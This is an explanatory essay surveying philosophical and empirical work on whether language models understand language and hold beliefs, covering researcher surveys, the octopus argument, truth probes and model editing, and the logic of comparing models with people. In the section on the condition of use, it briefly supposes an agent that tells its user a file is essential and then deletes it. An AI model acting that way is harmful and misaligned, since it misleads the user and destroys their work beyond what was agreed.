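*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) analysed survey answers from 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The survey asked whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed at least weakly. For models that also learn from images or other kinds of data, 67 per cent agreed.

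The even split partly reflects who answered. Agreement was 61 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Europe, and the survey over-represented US researchers. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked people to answer based on how they thought the field should use the word. Two researchers who agreed on every fact about language models could therefore have given opposite answers.

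A later survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), asked about intelligence instead. It collected complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025, and only 29 per cent called current systems intelligent. This doesn't show that opinion had turned against the models, because someone can deny that today's systems are intelligent and still think that a future one could understand language. Most respondents (83 per cent) considered reasoning relevant to intelligence, but only 23 per cent said the same of being situated in a physical environment. According to the best-known argument against text-only understanding, understanding doesn't require a body either, but it does require some contact with the world outside the text.

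### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

that is, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use it to communicate. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to an actual window, so the intent concerns something outside language. Their argument then has four steps:

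1. Meaning connects expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only to predict text gets the expressions but not what they connect to.
3. The expressions alone do not contain enough information to work out the connection.
4. Such a model therefore cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk easily. But when A describes a new coconut catapult and asks about B's experience of building one, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea,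 great job!", because it has no idea what a coconut or a rope is. When a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't offer any useful help.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which the octopus story supports mainly by intuition. In 2019 Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would do much better, but that doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because they exempt systems whose training includes information beyond form. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images, as well as on text.

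One reply is that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words and concepts. In 2022 Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill pointed out that people understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such machine exists. This reply works well for a word like "justice" but less well for "coconut", since most people who know that word could recognize a coconut.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen have a better answer for "coconut". As Borchmann (2025) summarises it in *Language Models Model Language*, the words in the training text are already linked to things in the world through the people who wrote them. Someone who has only read about coconuts can still talk about them, because the word belongs to a community of speakers, some of whom have seen one. The octopus might also be able to refer to coconuts without being able to recognise one, depending on whether it belongs to that community.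 Bender and Koller could still object that referring to a coconut is not the same as working out what A wants.

The strongest reply challenges the third step by denying that real text is pure form. Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without showing it what any of them does, and then asking it to run one. They concede that some of this code includes tests that give the correct output for a given input, but argue that a developer would have to equip the model to recognise and interpret them. The Qwen model that Sahin and colleagues studied makes this claim doubtful. It could determine whether a Python list had changed after a program copied it, though its designers had presumably not built in a way to interpret such tests.

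Ordinary English text also contains questions followed by answers, and instructions followed by reports of what happened. Either such text counts as contact with the world, in which case hardly any language model learns from form alone, or it doesn't, and models seem to learn some meaning from form. The reply is limited because a program's output is often text, whereas a coconut is not. *Philosophy of understanding*, a section of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), concluded that nobody had shown whether such models could understand language, and that still seems right.

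Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children. Dutch-speaking children who watched German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person spoke to them but not when they heard a recording. Psychologists made these findings long before the dispute about language models. They show how children learn, but not whether a different kind of learner could learn from text alone.

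### Several kinds of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, propose broadening what counts as understanding. They describe human understanding as based on concepts, which are mental models of things, events and their causes. Concepts let people predict and explain a great deal from little data. Language models may instead rely on enormous numbers of statistical correlations.

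BERT, an early language model from Google, did nearly as well as people on a test of reasoning about arguments. In one question, test-takers read the argument that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, then choose whether it fits with car theft being a felony or not being a felony. Researchers later found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than chance.

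Machine learning researchers call it a shortcut when a system relies on correlations instead of humanlike understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether that word still makes sense if the correlations become so extensive that the system can do everything human understanding does, or more. They suggest AI may have created "new modes of understanding" suited to problems with a lot of data, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes.

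Mitchell and Krakauer's proposal that there are different modes of understanding lets both sides of the dispute be right. But as *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes, they don't define understanding, so it is hard to tell what would fail to count as a mode of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) is more definite. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, it separates accounts on which a system understands if it performs well enough from accounts on which it also needs suitable internal models. The same distinction applies to people. A student who solves every physics problem by plugging numbers into formulas understands physics on the first kind of account, but perhaps not on the second. Applying the distinction to both people and machines is fairer than setting a standard for machines alone, though neither paper's classification is a discovery about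 students.

Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the earlier paper with David Krakauer, remains doubtful about the models. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works differently from human intelligence, and that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it. She wants them to adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals.

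One cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to small movements that its questioners made without knowing it. The investigation taught psychologists that people running experiments can give away answers unintentionally. They learned this because someone looked for the cause of the horse's success, which a debate over whether to call it arithmetic would not have revealed.

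### Language as the totality of texts

Borchmann redefines "language" rather than "understanding". He adopts the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak's definition of language as everything people say and write. On this view, grammar is linguists' summary of frequent patterns in texts and doesn't require a hidden system in the speaker's mind. A network that learns the patterns in a large collection of texts is therefore a direct model of language. Borchmann considers it irrelevant whether the network has human-like understanding, just as it is irrelevant whether a calculator understands 1 + 2.

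Under this definition, models count in principle as masters of language, though imperfect ones, because their training text is an unrepresentative part of everything people say and write. The definition also rules out Bender and Koller's objection, because a model of texts needs no contact with the things the texts describe. But Mańczak accepted that a dictionary cannot define every word using other words without going in a circle, so the meanings of some words have to be self-evident. Bender and Koller could fairly ask how a model learns those meanings. Borchmann thinks direct contact with the world plays a limited role, if any.

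Mańczak defined language as a body of texts decades before language models existed, so he did not devise the definition to include them. Borchmann, however, chose it after they had succeeded. Most people are asking whether a model understands a request, and the definition doesn't help with that because it doesn't cover what any user of a language, human or machine, understands.

Mańczak's interest in frequency led him to claims about how people's speech changes, without the help of a language model. For example, the Latin verb *ambulare* ("to walk") wore down to *aller* in everyday French but kept a fuller form, *ambler*, as a rarer term in horse riding.

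### Explicit questions about invented words

Elliot Murphy and colleagues argued in 2025 that ChatGPT lacks basic principles of linguistic structure, partly because it failed explicit questions about grammar. In one question, the model had to pretend that "glart" can refer to a group of alien creatures or to the action of pleasing, and say whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. One way to judge the sentence is to compare it with "Dogs cats chase bites mice", in which "bites" should be "bite".

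Futrell and Mahowald reply that even they, as professional linguists, were not sure how to answer. The question does not specify, for instance, whether the subject of the verb is the creature that pleases or the one that is pleased. They expect many people would do badly too. When they tried the question on Claude Opus 4.6, it gave the answer Murphy and colleagues intended and pointed out the same ambiguity. They admit that they picked one of the more fanciful questions and that a single prompt is weak evidence.

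Murphy and colleagues also asked for a diagram of the structure of "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", in line with one of Chomsky's theories. Lupyan (2025) answers in *Large language models have learned to use language* that what counts is using language, which his five-year-old does very well even though he cannot draw such a diagram.

The comparison with people shows that someone can be competent in a language without passing these tests, but not that models understand what they write. A child who cannot draw the diagram may still build the structure unconsciously, and a model may or may not do the same. Futrell and Mahowald add that a model might use one system to answer questions about grammar and another to write ordinary text. Their prediction that many people would fail is also untested, although researchers could easily ask a few hundred adults the "glart" question.

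In an informal experiment, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences with as little meaning as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated the two sets as about equally meaningless.

Lupyan observes that models trained only to predict text give grammatical sentences higher probabilities but seem unable to say whether a sentence is grammatical. They gain this ability after a little further training on following instructions, even when the examples include no questions about grammar. The same training makes them much better at conversation, so he wonders whether the two abilities are causally connected. Here researchers can use a known fact about people to interpret the models, rather than using the models to understand people. Children talk long before they can judge grammar explicitly, which suggests that conversation does not depend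 on this ability.

Lupyan ends with a short story by Terry Bisson in which bears learn to use fire. People could insist it is not real fire, or reconsider what bears can do and what controlling fire requires.

### Creativity redefined

Researchers who study creativity faced a similar choice, and one openly chose to change the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists usually require a creative product to be both new and valuable. AI systems can now meet that standard. Runco (2023) argues in *Updating the Standard Definition of Creativity* that developments in AI "compel an update", and recommends adding authenticity and intentionality. Output that is original and effective but lacks these would count as "artificial creativity".

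This is redefinition in the sense used here, because the new requirements were added in response to what machines can do and exclude them. Runco states this reason openly. The requirements could still be useful, but researchers would have to apply them to people too. A chemist may discover a valuable material by accident, and a songwriter may write a brilliant advertisement for a product he or she dislikes. If psychologists still called both of them creative, they would be holding machines to a different standard. To stop calling them creative, psychologists would need evidence that intention and authenticity affect how people create.

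### Do models make human thought less mysterious?

Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, thinks language models can teach us about people, whatever we call the models' abilities. Most scientists believe the mind is physical, but they have had little idea how it produces its most impressive feats. One of these is what Chomsky called the creative aspect of language use. Someone walking to class who sees a clown juggling iPhones will have something to say about it, and no simple list of rules seems able to explain their choice of words. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could respond sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and Chomsky thought science might never explain how people do so.

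Sripada argues that models are proof that at least one kind of mechanism can do this. Researchers can also investigate the mechanism by inspecting a model, damaging parts of it and retraining it. Sripada also thinks models and people probably share some principles. If so, explaining the models would help explain human cognition.

The existence of such a machine is good evidence against Descartes and weakens the case for thinking the ability is beyond science. But as Sripada accepts, it does not explain how people do it. Chomsky also described human speech as not controlled by a stimulus, and it is debatable whether a model that responds to prompts meets that condition.

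*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) is less hopeful. Anyone who can build a mechanical calculator understands arithmetic, but engineers can build a chatbot without understanding how people use language. The paper reviews the history of language technology and concludes that the technology has not substantially deepened our understanding of how human minds process language. This conclusion is compatible with Sripada's hopes for the future, but it is a little too harsh about the past, because researchers have used language models to show that prediction explains much of how readers move forward through a sentence but not why they go back.

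### Rules and use

None of these redefinitions of understanding, language or creativity has produced a new finding about people. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) make the proposal most closely connected to such findings in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. They separate formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to use language in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that English speakers can say "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence also draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people.

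In the human brain, a network of areas, usually on the left side, responds when people hear, read or produce sentences. It does not respond this way when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer programs or think about what someone else believes. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language through brain damage, can still play chess, do arithmetic and reason about causes. Much of adult thought can therefore continue without the language network.

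The distinction between formal and functional competence guards against assuming that a system that writes well must think well, or that one that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. *Large Language Models* (2023) likens it to Bender and Koller's distinction between form and meaning, but the two differ in where they place the meanings of words and their combinations. The brain's language network responds to these meanings as well as to grammar, so Mahowald and colleagues count them as formal. They count general knowledge of the world, which Bender and Koller also include in meaning, as functional.

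In 2023 Mahowald and colleagues judged that models had nearly human formal competence in English but uneven functional competence. For instance, models recognised the pattern in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble inferring that the semantics was better too. The judgement about functional competence is now dated. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers had trained these models further for reasoning, which fits Mahowald and colleagues' view that predicting words may not be enough for functional competence.

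The distinction between knowing a language's rules and being able to use the language came from research on people and applies to them, so it was not invented to exclude machines. So far, research on language models has added only the question of whether a system that uses language well needs separate mechanisms for rules and for use. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) looks for this division inside models.

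The models' success also suggests an opposing hypothesis, that language contributes more to human intelligence than many cognitive scientists have assumed. Lupyan and colleagues raise this possibility in *How important is language for human like intelligence* (2026) because networks gain so much from training on language. They note that the most direct test of whether language is special would be to compare such networks with others trained only on non-linguistic data.

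Aphasia does not rule this hypothesis out, because adults who lose their language have already had decades to learn with it. Language could be necessary for acquiring an ability but not for using it later. Deaf people who gain access to language late are also late to understand that others can hold false beliefs. Psychologists could use tasks that need no words to test whether the same delay affects other abilities that models seem to get from text, such as reasoning about causes.

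## What counts as having a belief

Philosophers disagree about belief much as they disagree about understanding. Some think a language model can believe that Paris is the capital of France, and others think it has no beliefs at all. This dispute is about what it takes to have a belief, which is a separate question from whether models can attribute beliefs to others. Philosophers developed several answers with people in mind, long before language models existed.

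### Three accounts of belief

On one account, a belief is a representation stored in the mind. Suppose Ana puts beer in the fridge before work. Her brain stores something that means "there is beer in the fridge", and this helps cause her to open the fridge when she wants a drink that evening. If her brain stores no such representation, she doesn't have the belief, even if she says she does. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who defend such an account, think that a scientific theory of belief has to describe what causes people's behaviour.

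On a second account, a belief is a pattern of tendencies to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She tends to say so if asked, refuses to wear them, feels revolted when she sees them and thinks less of a friend's taste if the friend buys a pair. No list of these tendencies is complete. For example, she might wear the dungarees to put off a suitor because she finds them hideous. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain produces extraverted behaviour, but being an extravert consists in the behaviour and feelings, so someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted.

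Schwitzgebel also argues that this is the kind of belief people care about. Imagine that Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan acts, thinks and feels in all the same ways but has a different kind of brain. If "belief" applied only to Trina, we would need another word for what the two share, and we would use that word far more often.

The third account, interpretationism, comes from Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, someone has a belief if attributing it, along with other beliefs and desires, is the best way to make sense of what they do. If a woman runs towards a bus stop, we suppose she wants to catch a bus and believes it is about to leave. We can then predict she will slow down if someone tells her it is ten minutes late. As Schwitzgebel notes, a figure of solid balsa wood would have beliefs on this account if it could somehow behave just as a believer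 does. Schwitzgebel's own account is more demanding because it includes conscious experiences, such as the feeling of revulsion.

### When the answer depends on the wording

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then counted along the row and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. On other occasions it got the answer right or wrong without contradicting itself so openly. Models can also give different answers when someone rewords a question.

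If beliefs are stored representations, inconsistent answers don't settle whether a model has a belief. The model may have stored the fact but sometimes fail to retrieve it, as a person can know a name but be unable to recall it. Or it may have stored separate associations for different wordings. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes an experiment that suggests the second explanation can be right. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But other researchers found that such changes tend to work in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". People can have a milder form of this problem. A student of French may know at once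 that *chien* means "dog" but struggle to recall the French word for "dog".

On the dispositional account, a model that answers a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another has some of a believer's tendencies but lacks others. Schwitzgebel calls this "in-between believing" when it happens in people, and Chalmers suggests treating such models the same way. An interpretationist would ask which attribution best predicts the answers. If the errors follow the wording closely, saying that the model gets this wrong when the question contains a negative may be more useful than attributing to it any belief about the subject.

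Sceptics often cite such failures to argue that models have no mental states, because their humanlike behaviour breaks down too easily. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) examines this argument but still defends attributing undemanding states, such as beliefs, to models. That seems reasonable for facts on which a model is consistent. Claude's inconsistency about manganese is a reason to doubt that it had a belief about manganese, but little reason to doubt that it had one about Paris.

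### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Researchers can find out how strongly a person believes something by paying for accurate forecasts. Under one scheme, based on the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x of rain receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it rains and 1 − x² dollars if it doesn't. If her real degree of belief is p, she expects to receive

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²).

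The derivative of this with respect to x is 2(p − x), which is zero when x = p, so she does best by announcing the probability she believes. If she is 70 per cent sure of rain, she expects 79 cents for saying 0.7 and 70 cents for saying 1.

A language model can't collect the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. They set four conditions, each a matter of degree, for calling such a state belief-like. The table applies the conditions to a model that marks "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as true.

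| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The marks are mostly right on settled facts | The model also marks "Penguins can fly" as false |
| Coherence | The marks fit together and survive rewording | It marks "Umbrellas do not help keep people dry" as false |
| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way on different subjects | A method for reading the marks on sentences about umbrellas also works for cities and numbers |
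| Use | The marks guide the model's output as beliefs would | Changing the mark changes the model's advice about umbrellas |

To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers could tell the model that it is raining and ask whether someone should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. After the model recommends the umbrella, they push the state towards "false" and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper because it offers at least some protection, the state functions as a belief. If the model starts writing nonsense, they may have damaged it.

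Although beliefs can be false, Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a condition, partly because true beliefs would help to explain why models do so well. They also follow Davidson, who argued that nobody can begin to interpret a stranger without assuming that most of the stranger's beliefs are true. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, before moving on to complex ones, such as monetary policy.

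People do not always meet the condition of use. In a blog post, *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (2023), Schwitzgebel discusses the belief that all races are intellectually equal. A manager might sincerely say this and defend it consistently, yet be surprised whenever a Black colleague makes a clever suggestion and give the hardest projects to white colleagues. What he says is accurate and coherent, and it guides how he argues but not how he assigns work. On the dispositional account, he is an in-between case. If beliefs are stored representations, he may have two that conflict, or one belief and a habit that bypasses it. An interpreter who attributes the belief to him will predict what he says accurately but will often be wrong about his decisions.

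A similar gap is harder to find in a model that can only write text. It could appear in agents, which are models that can also take actions such as editing files. If an agent told its user a file was essential and then deleted it, the same question would arise as with the manager.

We don't require uniformity of people. We say that someone believes 2 + 2 = 4 without asking whether their brain marks truths about arithmetic and geography in the same way. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the condition departs from some popular accounts of belief, and defend it on practical grounds. If a model marked truth differently for every subject, researchers could not use what they learned about one subject to read its beliefs about another. This is a good reason to look for uniformity, but a model that lacked it could still have beliefs by the standards we use for people.

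### Truth probes and negation

Researchers look for these states with probes, small programs that they train to tell from a model's internal activity whether a sentence is true. The simplest kind calculates

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b,

where the h's are activations in the model and training sets the w's and b. A score above zero counts as "true".

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported probes that were highly accurate on their test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that these included no negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. Accuracy also fell when they had trained the probes on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that merely coincided with truth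 in the original set.

Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find language models' beliefs by looking for coherence, which doesn't require researchers to know the right answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. Their method was fragile, which Levinstein and Herrmann explain by pointing out that properties other than truth, such as being believed by most Westerners, can also satisfy coherence.

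These failures led other researchers to look for states that remain reliable signs of belief when sentences are negated or combined. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity separating true from false could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues developed a probe that reads whole facts from a model as it processes a short text. The probe detects names and countries, then pairs them to recover facts such as "Greg lives in Italy." Chalmers points out that this is still far from a method that could discover beliefs nobody had thought to look for. The earlier failures show that some early probes did not measure belief, but they leave open whether models have beliefs.

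### Belief-like states without a mind

Chalmers proposes a way of describing models that doesn't depend on whether they have minds. For example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Few people think it literally believes or wants anything, but these states explain what it does. Chalmers calls such states generalised propositional attitudes. An ordinary propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, such as believing or hoping that it will rain. A generalised one plays a similar part in explaining behaviour but need not be mental.

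In his later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers says that the systems we talk to have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-belief if interpreting it as having that belief makes sense of its behaviour. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) points out that this is exactly how interpretationists define belief. Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term, so people who reject interpretationism can use it too. The same post objects that the definition is too easy to meet, since even a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, could have some quasi-beliefs. This doesn't matter for predicting what a system will do, but it means that finding quasi-beliefs in a model tells us very little about how far the model resembles a person.

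Schwitzgebel suggests a similar term, "belief*", for a state that has the behavioural side of belief, whether or not the system is conscious. A model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if it consistently says so, rarely denies it, draws the obvious conclusions and doesn't change its answer without new evidence. In 2025 Schwitzgebel thought models met this standard for common knowledge like this, but not in general.

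Chalmers's new word doesn't change the meaning of "belief", but Schwitzgebel expects that meaning to change. A nursing robot might leave a patient's pills in a drawer, return to the drawer after someone has moved them, and ask whether anyone has moved the pills. People will find it natural to say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. Because the asterisk in "belief*" is hard to pronounce, they will eventually drop it, and "belief" will literally cover such cases. That would be a redefinition for convenience, and nobody would have learned anything new about human belief.

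### The case for belief and the case against

Some philosophers ask whether models have beliefs in the ordinary sense. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider two requirements, internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that models meet the first on several leading theories of representation. One example is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. Using a probe, the researchers could read from the network's activity which squares held black pieces and which held white. When they changed the activity to represent a white piece instead of a black one, the network's moves suited the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about dispositions to act suggestive but not decisive.

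A second argument starts from the idea that a language model is like a library, whose books refer to things only because their authors did. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald point out that models can use names for things that no earlier author named. This is easier to explain by attributing beliefs and intentions to the model than by describing its internal workings. If interpretationism is true, the success of that explanation is direct evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions. Lederman and Mahowald don't claim to prove interpretationism, but they argue that anyone who gives it some probability should become more confident that models have beliefs. Suppose someone gives interpretationism a probability of 0.3. If it is true, the new names raise the probability that models have beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9, and if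 it is false, that probability stays at 0.1. The overall probability then rises from 0.22 to 0.34. How strongly the new names support the conclusion that models have beliefs depends almost entirely on how plausible one finds interpretationism.

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) warned against saying that models "know" or "believe" things, because a bare model only predicts which words come next. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a state can represent the world without being a belief, because beliefs have their own standard of correctness. If the weather is dry, I am mistaken if I believe it is raining, but not if I only suppose so for the sake of argument. A bare model that continues a flat-earther's essay with more claims about a flat earth has made a good prediction, and it is hard to see what would make it mistaken about the earth.

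Herrmann and Levinstein reply that a system's goal doesn't settle how it reaches that goal. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, and people came to track the truth in the process. A model might likewise represent what is true because this helps it predict text, even false text. Companies also train chatbots further, partly by rewarding true answers. Shanahan (2024) has since clarified in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the warning was mainly about bare models, and that talk of belief becomes more appropriate as engineers build them into systems that do more.

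The strongest remaining argument that these larger systems lack full beliefs is that they may not be conscious. If Schwitzgebel is right that believing includes tendencies to feel surprise or doubt, an unconscious system is at best an in-between believer, however much it behaves like a full one. Interpretationists deny that belief requires these feelings, and no experiment on a model's answers could settle that disagreement. Chalmers thinks the disagreement is partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief and people are arguing over which one should be called "belief".

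### Real patterns

Interpretationism has to explain how beliefs can be real if they don't each correspond to something in the head. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, including those who have never thought about it. Their brains are unlikely to contain a separate entry for this and every similar belief. Dennett answered that beliefs are real patterns.

A pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every detail. A row of 1,000 squares, each black or white, takes 1,000 bits to list. If the colours alternate in blocks of ten with 17 exceptions, we can instead state the rule and the positions of the exceptions, which take about 10 bits each, or about 170 in total. The pattern is real despite the exceptions, regardless of what process produced the squares. Similarly, saying that a woman at a bus stop believes the bus is about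 to leave lets us predict a great deal about her without describing her neurons.

Futrell and Mahowald call subjects and clauses real patterns in this sense. Linguists can predict that English speakers will say "are" in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table" because "keys" is the subject, even if no single circuit in a brain or a network corresponds to "subject".

The philosophers Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman object that Futrell and Mahowald, who describe a tidy grammar on top of a messy system, may have the idea backwards. According to Futrell and Mahowald's summary, the objection draws on the Game of Life, one of Dennett's own examples, in which simple rules produce complicated patterns. The game is a grid of cells that are on or off. A cell will be on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is already on and two of them are. These rules produce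 shapes such as the glider, which moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone who knows this can predict that a glider will have moved 100 squares after 400 steps, without working out each cell.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than gliders, because the brain processes behind beliefs are also messy. That is a good reply, since Dennett's definition requires only that the pattern make the data easier to describe. Nefdt and Ladyman's other question, whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, is harder, because a pattern in what people say could be real and still reveal little about how they produce it.

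In a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Raphaël Millière suggests narrowing this gap by looking for algorithms that predict both a model's normal output and how it will behave when researchers change its internal activity. Any network could count as running any algorithm if the way of matching the algorithm's steps to the network's activity were complicated enough. Millière would therefore allow only fairly simple matches and require the algorithm to predict the results of new interventions. Futrell and Mahowald welcome such work but doubt that it will often identify one algorithm as the real one.

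### Has work on models changed the theory of human belief?

These philosophers mostly apply ideas about human belief to models. Dennett and Schwitzgebel had developed their accounts before chatbots became common, and Herrmann and Levinstein took much of theirs from decision theory. None of them reports having changed their view of human belief because of a model. Sripada's view of how people acquire fast and slow thinking, by contrast, did change.

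Language models have at least prompted people to repeat old doubts about human belief. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk in which an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent. The reply is fair, but it is based on studies of people.

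Chalmers expects models to help test theories of what gives a mental state its content. In 1974 David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes and desires. Nobody could do this with a real person. With a model, researchers have nearly all the relevant facts, so they can check whether a theory picks out states that the model uses. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about. Probes show that such information can be present without the model using it, which suggests that these theories need a further condition.

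The failure on negation also suggests an experiment with people. Researchers could train a program to tell from brain scans whether someone believes the sentence they are reading, using only sentences without negation, and then test it on negated ones. If it failed, it would have been detecting something other than belief, such as how familiar the combination of words is. If it succeeded, and also worked on topics outside its training, that would be evidence that people's brains mark what they believe in a fairly uniform way. The dispositional account and interpretationism both leave open whether brains do this.

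## Whether a model can be evidence about people

It is tempting to skip experiments on people when a model behaves like them, or when its internal activity resembles brain activity, and to conclude that it works as people do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the logic behind this conclusion. In simplified form, the argument goes:

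1. If the model worked as people do, it would behave as they do.
2. The model behaves as they do.
3. Therefore, the model works as people do.

The third statement does not follow from the other two. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and Bayesian Spectacles' *Is Polya’s Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* gives an everyday example. Suppose Socrates is always in a foul mood after getting up early. If he is in a foul mood today, he may have got up early, or something else may have annoyed him.

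The argument would be valid if its first premise were reversed: if a model behaves as people do, it works as they do. Guest and Martin think that many papers about networks and brains let readers assume this, although hardly any scientist would defend it. Their counterexample is two clocks that look the same and show the same time, but one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. Someone who had opened only the first might conclude that the second needs winding. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realizability.

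It does follow from the first premise that a model that behaves differently from people also works differently. Guest and Martin point out that researchers rarely draw this conclusion. An image-recognition network may call a panda a gibbon after changes to the photograph that nobody can see, but researchers then tend to say that the network needs better training or a better design. When models failed altered false-belief stories, some sceptics were quicker to conclude that the models don't work as people do, even though nobody had yet tested people on those stories.

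Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent, and scientists could hardly do without it. A match between a model and people can be evidence that they work alike even though it proves nothing. Its strength depends on how likely the match would be if they worked differently:

odds after the match = odds before it × P(match | works alike) / P(match | works differently).

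Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model works as people do, and is sure that such a model would match human behaviour. If a model that worked differently had only a 10 per cent chance of matching, observing a match raises the probability that the model works as people do to 53 per cent. If that chance was 90 per cent, a match raises the probability only to 11 per cent.

Language models are usually closer to the second case, because engineers train them on what people have written. An extreme example is Centaur, which researchers trained to reproduce people's responses in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that its close fit to human behaviour is unsurprising, since that was the goal of its training. A match that the training did not aim for, such as making the same unusual errors as people, would be better evidence.

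### What a model can show

A language model can be evidence for some conclusions about people even if it does not work the way people do. A model that does a task without a certain mechanism refutes the claim that the task requires that mechanism, just as a jet plane refutes the claim that flight requires flapping. Researchers have to establish both that the model really does the task and that it lacks the mechanism.

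The case of grammar comes closest to meeting both conditions, though only for learners exposed to far more language than a child hears. If a model developed grammatical structures during training, it learned them, so they did not have to be innate. The case of false beliefs is weaker, because Qwen may still need some components specific to beliefs.

A model can also suggest a hypothesis to test on people, as GPT-3 did with the effect of the word "thinks". The researchers' conclusions about people are based on the human answers, so they would hold even if GPT-3 turned out to work completely differently from people.

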